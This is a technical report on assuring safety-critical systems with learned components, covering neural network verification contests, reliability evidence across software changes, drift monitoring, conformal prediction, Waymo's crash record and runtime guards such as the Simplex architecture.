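A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the contest, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which involve changing only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because they contain operations more complicated than ReLUs. No tool proved any property on the traffic sign problems.

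Robust training makes proofs easier but reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network from the contest classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness at ε = 2/255 for 66.0 per cent. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

### Can the verifiers be wrong?

Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers, which included false verdicts and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 wrong answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. α,β-CROWN, the winner, made its mistake on a benchmark where the designers had planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend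 to miss.

False proofs are hard to catch elsewhere. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT was credited with solving all 200 of the vision transformer problems, against 123 for the winner. But the designers of that benchmark had removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample, and no tool found one in the rest, so a program that answered "proved" every time would have received the same score. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the contest provides little evidence that they are.

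The same caution applies to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It came second, with 3,108 solved problems and no penalties. Having no penalties is impressive, especially on the benchmarks with known answers or hidden counterexamples, but it does not prove the program correct. Requiring verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check would be a better safeguard, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

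Rounding is also a problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while a network runs on numbers of limited precision. If the margin is very close to zero, the answer may depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers fixed one version of that software to make the results reproducible, but a car maker would have to consider the chip in the car.

### The distance to language models

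Frontier language models are far outside this range. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Memory runs out well before that size, because bound propagation normally needs all the weights and several more large matrices on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two processors and got identical bounds with 34 to 39 per cent less peak memory on wide networks, but that saving is too small for a model the size of Kimi K2.

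The range of possible inputs is an even greater obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, and that any sound verifier limited to querying the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that examines the weights can avoid trying each prompt separately, but it needs a compact description of the set of prompts it must cover.

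An attention head is a part of a language model that weighs the words in its input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove that a head in GPT-2, a model from 2019, keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers that represent the input shift slightly. On the version with 355 million parameters, the method certified about 41 per cent of cases, taking roughly 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 91 per cent of cases, so many stable cases probably remained uncertified. For deeper layers, the method estimates an error term from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, so the result is weaker than a full proof.

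The shifts are also only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, according to Zhang and colleagues. A certificate for such a region covers no other prompt a user could type, and it concerns the model's attention, not whether an answer is true or harmless.

### The network inside a control loop

Proving a claim about a whole car or aircraft requires a model of how the vehicle moves as well as the network. When the network's inputs are a few physical quantities, engineers can sometimes verify the two together. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller. The task is to prove Lyapunov stability, which roughly means that a measure of the distance from the target keeps falling. Two tools settled all 80 problems, and 68 of the properties hold. However, the model of the quadrotor's motion is also a small trained network, so the proof applies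 to an approximation of the real dynamics.

A camera produces thousands of pixels as input, and nobody has an equation for how the world produces them. Research on aircraft taxiing offers two ways around this problem. The aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway, using camera images to estimate its sideways position and heading.

One approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Together, this network and the controller form a single network with four inputs. The LinearizeNN benchmark tests whether the combined network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, which can then replace the network in an analysis of the aircraft's motion. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, and the property holds in 59 of them. But the proofs cover only images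 that the second network can generate, which may not include a real taxiway with snow or a strange shadow.

The other approach replaces the perception network with its measured error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied it to TaxiNet, a taxiing network, in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They group the possible positions and headings into a small number of cells, then run the network on labelled images to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reports each cell for each true cell. In each cycle of a Markov chain, the model draws a reported cell using the probabilities in the table, the controller steers according to that report, and the aircraft moves to a new true cell. PRISM can compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, much as it computed the probability of a failed alarm in the medical service. The chain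 contains no pixels or weights, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

### When errors repeat

A confusion matrix counts errors on single images, so it doesn't show whether errors on consecutive frames tend to occur together. This matters because a control loop uses a sequence of images. Suppose the car's network misses a pedestrian in 2 per cent of frames, and the car hits her only if the network misses her in two consecutive frames. With the same confusion matrix, the probability of hitting her is 0.04 per cent if the errors are independent, but 2 per cent if every miss repeats, for instance because her coat is dark.

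Longer sequences make the difference greater. If 4 per cent of pedestrians are hard to see, and the network misses them half the time but never misses the others, the miss rate for single frames is again 2 per cent. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.04 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 26,000, whereas independent errors would give about 1 in 10¹⁷. Engineers can add "hard to see" as a state of the Markov chain, but they need test sequences of many different pedestrians to estimate its probabilities.

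The 2 per cent miss rate is also an estimate. If it comes from 20 misses in 1,000 independent test frames, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. Even if errors are independent, the probability of two misses could range from 0.015 to 0.094 per cent.

A single table also doesn't show when the network is likely to be wrong. In *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components*, Scheerer (2023) models the AI component's uncertainty as a function of factors in its surroundings, such as brightness and contrast, and feeds the result into a reliability model of the whole system. Engineers can then compare designs before they build one.

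DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, runs one or more checks on the network for each input, such as a test of local robustness around the current image. Engineers compile one confusion matrix for inputs that pass and another for those that fail, and a program searches for controllers that meet the safety requirements in the resulting Markov model. Suppose 90 per cent of frames pass the check, with a miss rate of 1 per cent, and the other 10 per cent have a miss rate of 11 per cent. The overall miss rate is still 2 per cent, but the car can slow down whenever the check fails, so only 0.9 per cent of all frames have a miss and no warning. This is probably the best use of local robustness in a control loop, because the test may help to predict which answers are wrong even when it can't show whether a given answer is right. Engineers have to measure whether it does so for a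 particular network.

### Combining proofs with tests

Some parts of a system are simple enough to prove correct even if the perception network is not. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines proofs, simulation tests and explicit assumptions into one guarantee. The engineer gives each component a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold.

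Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system that measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate too, however wrong the camera is, because the median always lies between their two readings. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also proved that a safety filter commands full braking whenever the measured distance is too short.

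Both sensor guarantees apply in 35 per cent of the simulated situations. These need no testing, so the tool spends all its simulation time on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, it could guarantee with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55 per cent, less than the combined method reached in 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined method gave 99.81 per cent and whole-system testing 99.61 per cent, so the combined method halved the upper bound on the failure rate. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean, which checks every proof, would have rejected an invalid one.

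The rule for combining components avoids the problem of repeated errors. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1,

even if their failures tend to occur together. In the braking example, Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes slow the car as specified in at least 99 per cent of cases. The final figure of 94.59 per cent therefore implies a bound of 95.59 per cent for perception.

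The tool also assumes independence when it multiplies confidence levels (0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998). That assumption holds only if an error in one piece of evidence doesn't make an error in another more likely. For example, if an engineer tests two components in the same flawed simulator, the results may mislead her about both.

The examples also show less about learned components than a reader might conclude from the numbers. The "camera" in the braking system is the true distance plus a little random noise, with no neural network involved. Vin and colleagues assumed the sensor guarantees without testing them, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The study does establish that proofs about ordinary components can reduce the testing that an unproved component needs.

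### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

None of this proves that the network correctly detects what is there. To prove that, an engineer would need a complete specification, which learned components lack. For pedestrian detection, the specification would be a rule that determines whether any possible image shows a pedestrian. Such a rule would itself be a pedestrian detector, and if it worked well, the car could use it instead of the network.

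Local robustness avoids the difficulty by having a person label one photograph and requiring the same label for almost identical images. The region these images cover is very small, and in the MetaRoom benchmark it corresponds to camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A photograph taken a moment later from a moving car lies far outside it. Enlarging the region by increasing ε doesn't solve this, because a large enough change to the pixels can remove the pedestrian from the picture, which changes the correct label.

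Specifications for text have a similar problem. For the safeNLP benchmark, researchers took sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, reworded them without changing their meaning, and converted each version into a point with 30 coordinates. The specification requires a filter to give the same classification everywhere in the smallest box containing these points. The filter fails in 662 of 1,080 cases. But most points in a box may correspond to no sentence, so some of the failures might never occur in use. The box may also exclude rewordings that the researchers did not think of.

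One option is to write the specification at a symbolic interface, where the network passes its result to the rest of the system. "The reported distance is within half a metre of the true distance" is a precise requirement that doesn't mention pixels. Vin and colleagues write their perception contracts this way. The ACAS Xu networks also take physical quantities as inputs, so engineers could write ten properties for them and prove or refute each one. When the input is a camera image, the requirement is just as clear, but checking it requires the true distance, which comes from a simulator or labelled data. Engineers can test the requirement on many images but cannot prove it for all of them.

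An engineer can also leave perception unspecified and state requirements only for the whole system, for example that the car must not hit anyone. Missing a pedestrian on the far pavement then doesn't matter, but detecting one in the road too late does. This is closer to what people want, and it avoids arguments about whether a reflection or a poster counts as a pedestrian. But the result also depends on the controller, the brakes and the traffic, and the engineer needs either a very large number of real encounters or a simulator whose images affect the network as real ones do.

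A more modest approach is to measure error rates with a confusion matrix. People label a sample of images, and the engineer reports how often the network disagrees with them, so she doesn't need a general definition of a pedestrian. For most camera systems this is the most practical option, and together with a requirement for the whole system it gives a figure that a regulator can use. But it treats correct perception as an environment assumption (D in the earlier notation) instead of proving it, and that assumption can be badly wrong in a new place. One of the traffic sign networks in VNN-COMP, trained on German signs, was right on 96.5 per cent of German test images, 88.2 per cent of Belgian ones and 81.5 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the test included only types of sign that also exist in the German data. A Markov model that used the German error rate would understate the Chinese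 one by a factor of about five.

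## How long test evidence stays valid after a change

The error rates in a safety calculation come from tests of one version of a system in one setting. When the version or the setting changes, engineers have to decide how much of the old evidence to keep. Keeping all of it saves the expense of retesting, but the error rates may no longer be correct, so the cautious choice is to discard it all and test again.

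### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a delivery robot completes n missions without a failure. If each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean missions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean missions, or about 47,000 missions if one of them fails. A fleet that runs 1,000 missions a week needs 30 weeks to collect 30,000. If its engineers change the software every week and count only the current version's missions, they can never show a failure rate below 3 in 1,000, even if the robot keeps improving.

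The rule also assumes that the missions are independent and resemble future use. A thousand trips along the same dry street may count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

Demonstrating very low failure rates by testing takes impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. The expected wait for the first failure is 114,000 years with ten copies running in parallel, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

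Extrapolating from past debugging doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs would help if the programs failed independently, but no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

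The argument has less force for systems that rarely have to act. If software receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could in theory reach the target in 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure probability per input and note that a varying one would require even more testing. The failure probability of a self-adaptive system normally varies.

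### Carrying evidence across a change

Engineers usually know something about a new version, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. As with the bound on catastrophic damage to the underwater robot, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method calculates the worst result among all the priors consistent with them.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to evidence from an older system. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old version fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. The new version's worst-case expected failure probability falls from 0.11 before any tests to 0.005 after ten failure-free tests and 0.00104 after 1,000.

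Then it almost stops falling, and is still 0.001 after 10,000 clean tests, because the assessor never rules out the possibility that both versions fail exactly once in 1,000 demands. To get a lower figure, she must give some probability to the old version being perfect. If she sets that probability at 50 per cent, the figure after 10,000 clean tests is about 0.00004.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old version has a 90 per cent chance of being perfect and a 10 per cent chance of failing on one demand in ten. The new version has the same chance of being perfect but otherwise fails on only one demand in a hundred, so it is expected to fail less often. Yet after 100 tests without a failure, its expected failure probability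 is 0.0004, more than a thousand times what the old version's prior would give, because 100 tests almost always expose a failure rate of one in ten but often miss a rate of one in a hundred.

Test evidence from before a change can count for much less than evidence from after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer. An assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Before seeing any results, she is 80 per cent sure that each season's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. She is also 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, her confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding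 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899. By the paper's estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

Those confidence figures appear too high for a worst case, because the stated beliefs also allow this prior:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |
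| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |
| 10% | Never fails | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

With this prior, Bayes' rule gives a confidence in the summer claim of 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. With a longer winter record of 10,000 clean scenarios, confidence drops to 0.755, because a record that long makes the last row more probable, where the car is perfect in winter but not good enough in summer.

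*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) had already described this effect and proposed a stronger assumption that removes it. Under this assumption, called "unconditional improvement", the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new situation is no worse than the old one, whatever the old failure rate was. That is reasonable if, for example, the only change is an extra, independent safety device, so that the new version fails only where the old one would also have failed. With the other figures unchanged, an unlimited clean winter record and 200 clean summer scenarios then guarantee a confidence of at least 0.915.

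Without any summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is exactly 0.9, the assessor's assumed confidence that the change did no harm. The old record cannot raise it above 0.9, however long that record is. Only tests after the change can.

For learned components, the assumption is hard to defend. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that could trigger emergency braking. They tested the network at successive stages of training, then replayed the same trips with the monitor switched on. Further training sometimes made the network a safer driver but the car as a whole less safe. For example, a network might cause 100 dangerous situations over a certain distance, of which the monitor resolves 95, leaving five crashes. After more training, the network might cause only 40,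 but these are harder to resolve and the monitor resolves 32, leaving eight crashes. Tests of the network alone would show an improvement, even though the car crashes more often.

### Detecting drift

Changes in the world don't appear in a system's version history as software updates do, so engineers look for drift in the data. In data drift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when winter brings a camera more dark and wet scenes. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as it would if a new traffic law changed the meaning of a flashing light from "slow down" to "stop". Label drift is a change in how often each answer occurs, for instance because more pedestrians are out in summer. New classes can also appear, such as the first electric scooters.

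These differences matter because a monitor can observe inputs immediately but often has no correct answers to compare the outputs with. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers then use drift in the inputs or predictions as a proxy for lost accuracy. This proxy is unreliable because harmless changes in the inputs cause false alarms, and concept drift can severely reduce accuracy while the inputs look the same.

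With correct answers, a detector can follow accuracy directly. One called FHDDM tracks accuracy over the last n predictions and raises an alarm when it falls below its earlier peak by more than

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ limits the risk of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05 and n = 100, accuracy has to drop by 12 percentage points. With n = 1,000, a drop of 4 points is enough, but the detector needs ten times as many labelled cases. Other detectors compare distributions. KSWIN, for example, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

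### Deciding when to retrain

An alarm doesn't settle whether to retrain. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a trade-off and add up the cost of a whole schedule:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period),

where α is the price of one retraining relative to the price of errors. Their method fits a simple regression to the way earlier models lost accuracy, then forecasts the errors of the current model and of possible replacements. It retrains if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost, the level that the actual cost should exceed only 5 per cent of the time.

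In one test, a model had to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. The results for a high price (α = 0.9) and a low one (α = 0.1) were:

| Method | Retrainings, high price | Total cost | Retrainings, low price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Earlier cost-aware method (CARA) | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
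| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift detector doesn't factor in the cost of retraining, so it behaves the same at both costs. The forecasting method comes close to perfect foresight when the retraining cost is high, but retrains less than half as often as it should when the cost is low. Over a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA did slightly better on flight delays, despite the abstract's claim of consistent gains on all seven.

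Regol and colleagues note that α is high where a new model needs extensive validation. For a safety-critical system, α should include the testing needed to replace lost evidence. If every retraining resets the count of clean missions, a one-point gain in accuracy may require 30,000 missions of testing, and a slightly outdated model with a long record can be the better choice.

### Lifelong self-adaptation

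Lifelong self-adaptation lets a system manage its own retraining. It adds a second loop above the adaptation loop to look for changes the current learner cannot handle and update the learner. Gheibi and Weyns (2024) tested this on a simulated network of 16 sensors with 1,296 possible configurations in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*. A classifier groups the configurations by packet loss and energy use, an operator ranks the groups, and the system picks a configuration from the highest-ranked group available.

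Interference can move the results outside every known group. After every ten rounds of adaptation, the upper loop counts the results that lie more than three standard deviations from all the groups. If these outliers make up at least 20 per cent of the results, a program fits new groups to them and prompts the operator to correct and rank the new groups.

Before the drift, all versions of the system lost about 10 per cent of packets. Under drift, packet loss was 38.0 per cent with a fixed classifier, 18.0 per cent with the upper loop and an operator, and 17.7 per cent with an ideal classifier, which took three days to compute from the complete data. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, which combines packet loss and energy use, the three versions scored 0.58, 0.80 and 0.81 respectively.

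With the upper loop but no operator, packet loss stayed at 38 per cent, because the system detected new groups but had no ranking for them. The ranking is part of the requirements R, and a program cannot learn from packet statistics what the network's owners want. The operator was also simulated, and always applied the owners' preferences correctly. Across six orders in which the groups could appear, the full method achieved clearly higher utility than the fixed classifier in three, and the fixed classifier already did well in the other three.

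### Conformal prediction

Engineers can attach a margin to each of a network's answers and guarantee how often the margin contains the true value, instead of measuring how often the network is wrong. The simplest method, split conformal prediction, needs only labelled cases that the network did not train on.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The engineer computes the size of its error on each of 99 labelled cases and sorts the errors. For 90 per cent coverage, she uses the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.8 metres, the system reports every new estimate as plus or minus 1.8 metres. A new case brings the total to 100 errors, and its error is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 in 100. For n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the engineer uses the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

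The method works even if the network is inaccurate, though the margins will then be wide. But the data must be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. If the 99 cases come from summer and the new one from a snowstorm, the new error will probably be near the top of the list, and the guarantee fails. Coverage is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of all cases occur at night, the margin could contain the true distance in 94 per cent of cases by day but only 50 per cent at night, and coverage would still be about 90 per cent overall.

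After an update to the network, the engineer cannot use the old errors, but she can reuse the 99 labelled images if the new version was not trained on them. She can run the new version on them and have a new margin within minutes. This takes far less testing than 30,000 missions because the claim is far weaker. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, she would need at least 9,999 cases.

An online version corrects itself when the data drift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed it in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference. After each prediction, the system learns the true answer and adjusts its permitted miss rate:

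new rate = old rate + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the truth lay outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses. After 10,000 predictions, the average miss rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the target, whatever the data do.

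That guarantee covers only the long-run average. If the permitted rate starts at 0.1, the system can miss 23 times in a row before the margin becomes unlimited. An unlimited margin always contains the true answer, but it is useless to a braking controller. The guarantee also requires the system to learn the true answer soon after each prediction.

### Models that adapt without labels

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps adjusting to the data it receives in use, without being given the correct answers. This can keep the model useful for longer as the data drifts, but the version in use may never have been tested. An update gate could check each adjustment, but not if the model changes with every batch of images.

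*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the error rate of the whole sequence of models and raising an alarm when it passes a set limit. The method uses confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that hold at all times at once. Ordinary intervals are unsuitable for constant checking because the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. If a monitor runs a fresh test every day with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 99 per cent. A confidence sequence keeps that chance at 5 per cent for the whole period.

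Without labels, the monitor has to estimate errors from signals such as the model's own uncertainty. This is the weak point, because a model that adapts to its own predictions can become more confident as it becomes less accurate. The estimate therefore needs an assumption about how uncertainty relates to error, which occasional labelled samples would help check.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars are a hard case for these ideas because their record is large and the system keeps changing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applied conservative Bayesian inference to road tests, put the company's total at more than 20 million autonomous miles. In November 2026, Fortune's article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* described the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year.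 According to that analysis, the cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

According to the same report, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company says nobody was hurt and nothing collided in the freeway incidents.

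Many software versions drove these miles, and pooling them gives a precise average. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. They would have had 270 over this distance, and an 82 per cent reduction leaves about 49. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is between about 76 and 87 per cent. But if a new version has had one injury crash in 5 million miles, its true crash rate could be anywhere from slightly above the human rate to almost zero.

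The average can also hide a worse version. If earlier versions drove 95 per cent of the miles with 85 per cent fewer crashes, and the latest drove the other 5 per cent with only 25 per cent fewer, the pooled figure is still 82 per cent fewer. To apply that figure to the latest version, an assessor has to believe that the updates did no harm. Even if each update has a 99 per cent chance of doing no harm, independently of the others, the chance that 50 updates all did no harm is only about 60 per cent.

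Successive versions are still related, because the same company builds and tests them, usually changes a small part at a time, and can correct a harmful update. It is therefore reasonable to treat the pooled miles as evidence about the process that produces the versions. A record of this length makes it unlikely that the process often releases cars much worse than human drivers. Littlewood and colleagues are wary of such arguments, however, because it is hard to show that software systems are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to another.

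A car that drives into a closed freeway lane without hurting anyone leaves the injury statistics unchanged, so even a perfect record of injuries would not reveal the fault. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a related loss of detail, in which a log records that a safety classifier failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. City miles are also weak evidence about freeway construction zones, which have different layouts, speeds and signs.

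Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that "safer than a human driver" is an inadequate test, partly because it is hard to find a comparable human baseline. Koopman (2023) asks what should follow if average safety improves greatly but the remaining deaths come from a defect that the maker could clearly fix. Cars can be safer on average and still have such a defect, so the 82 per cent figure is compatible with the decision to stop freeway rides. The figure is strong evidence that Waymo's cars caused less injury than human drivers would have on the roads they drove up to June. To judge the software version in use in November, a regulator would need the miles broken down by version and type of road, and a count of errors that hurt nobody.

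## Guarding an untrusted component at runtime

If every software update resets the count of failure-free missions, testing alone cannot show that a fast-changing system is safe. Runtime assurance avoids this problem by treating the changing component as untrusted. Engineers put a small, fixed guard between the component and the world, which switches to a trusted fallback or alters an action before the system breaks a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) argue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such a guard is generally easier to verify than the component it monitors, and that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when they change the component. That would save a lot of work in a self-adaptive system.

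### The Simplex design

The classic version is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but can't verify a faster program. They allow the fast program only to rearrange items, not to add, delete or change them. They also give it a time limit and check that its result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever the fast program does. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500.

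Steering commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. A Simplex system only checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. In each control cycle:

1. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through unchanged.
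4. Otherwise, the verified fallback controller takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in C, and u_act = u_b otherwise,

where u_des is the command the advanced controller wants, u_b is the backup command, u_act is the one the system executes, and C is the set of safe states.

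Designers also need a rule for switching back to the advanced controller, because switching too early may cause control to pass back and forth between it and the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses the average dwell time, a measure of how long the system stays with one controller, to decide when the fallback has stabilised the vehicle.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

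The guarantee also depends on the computer, which must prevent faults in the advanced controller from corrupting the guard and must run the guard on time in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if an operating-system fault crashes the fallback or the decision module.

### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable set is a smaller set of admissible states. If the system starts in this set, the fallback keeps it there from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller can prevent the crash.

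For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the set is easy to compute. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at rate b needs v²/2b to stop, so the recoverable states are those in which the distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/2b.

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If the guard checks every 0.1 s and the brakes take another 0.2 s to respond, the car may travel 6 m before it starts to slow down, so the guard must act at 46 m. If the sensor may also overestimate the distance by 10 m, the guard must act when the measured distance is 56 m.

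Even this margin assumes that the car holds its speed during those 0.3 seconds. If an untrusted controller accelerated at 3 m/s² instead, the car would reach 20.9 m/s and need nearly 50 m to stop, or 60 m with the sensor error. The braking rate is also an environment assumption. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s if the guard acted at a true distance of 46 m.

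Allowing for sensor error in the guard's proof requires larger margins, which cause more unnecessary interventions. Suppose a driver brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to stop 2 m behind a queue of traffic. With exact distances and the 0.3 s delay, the guard never intervenes. With the extra 10 m for sensor error, the guard brakes hard when the car is 19.5 m from the queue and has already slowed to 8.4 m/s, although the driver was never in danger.

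### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex checks whether one particular fallback can keep the system safe. A shield, used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, checks whether any safe strategy remains. It uses a model with a finite number of states and permits an action only if every state that might follow belongs to a set of states from which some strategy avoids harm forever. To find that set, an algorithm starts with all harmless states and repeatedly removes those in which every action might lead out of the set.

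For example, a robot can stand still or move towards a staircase, and each move may carry it one or two cells. When the robot is three cells away, the shield permits a move, because the robot can still stop at either cell it may reach. When it is two cells away, the shield blocks the move, because it could carry the robot onto the staircase. The robot can try any permitted action as it learns, even early in training. With several robots, which actions are safe for one also depends on the others.

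Control barrier functions suit continuous motion. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it, and a filter requires every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. The filter picks the command closest to what the advanced controller wanted among those that satisfy the condition.

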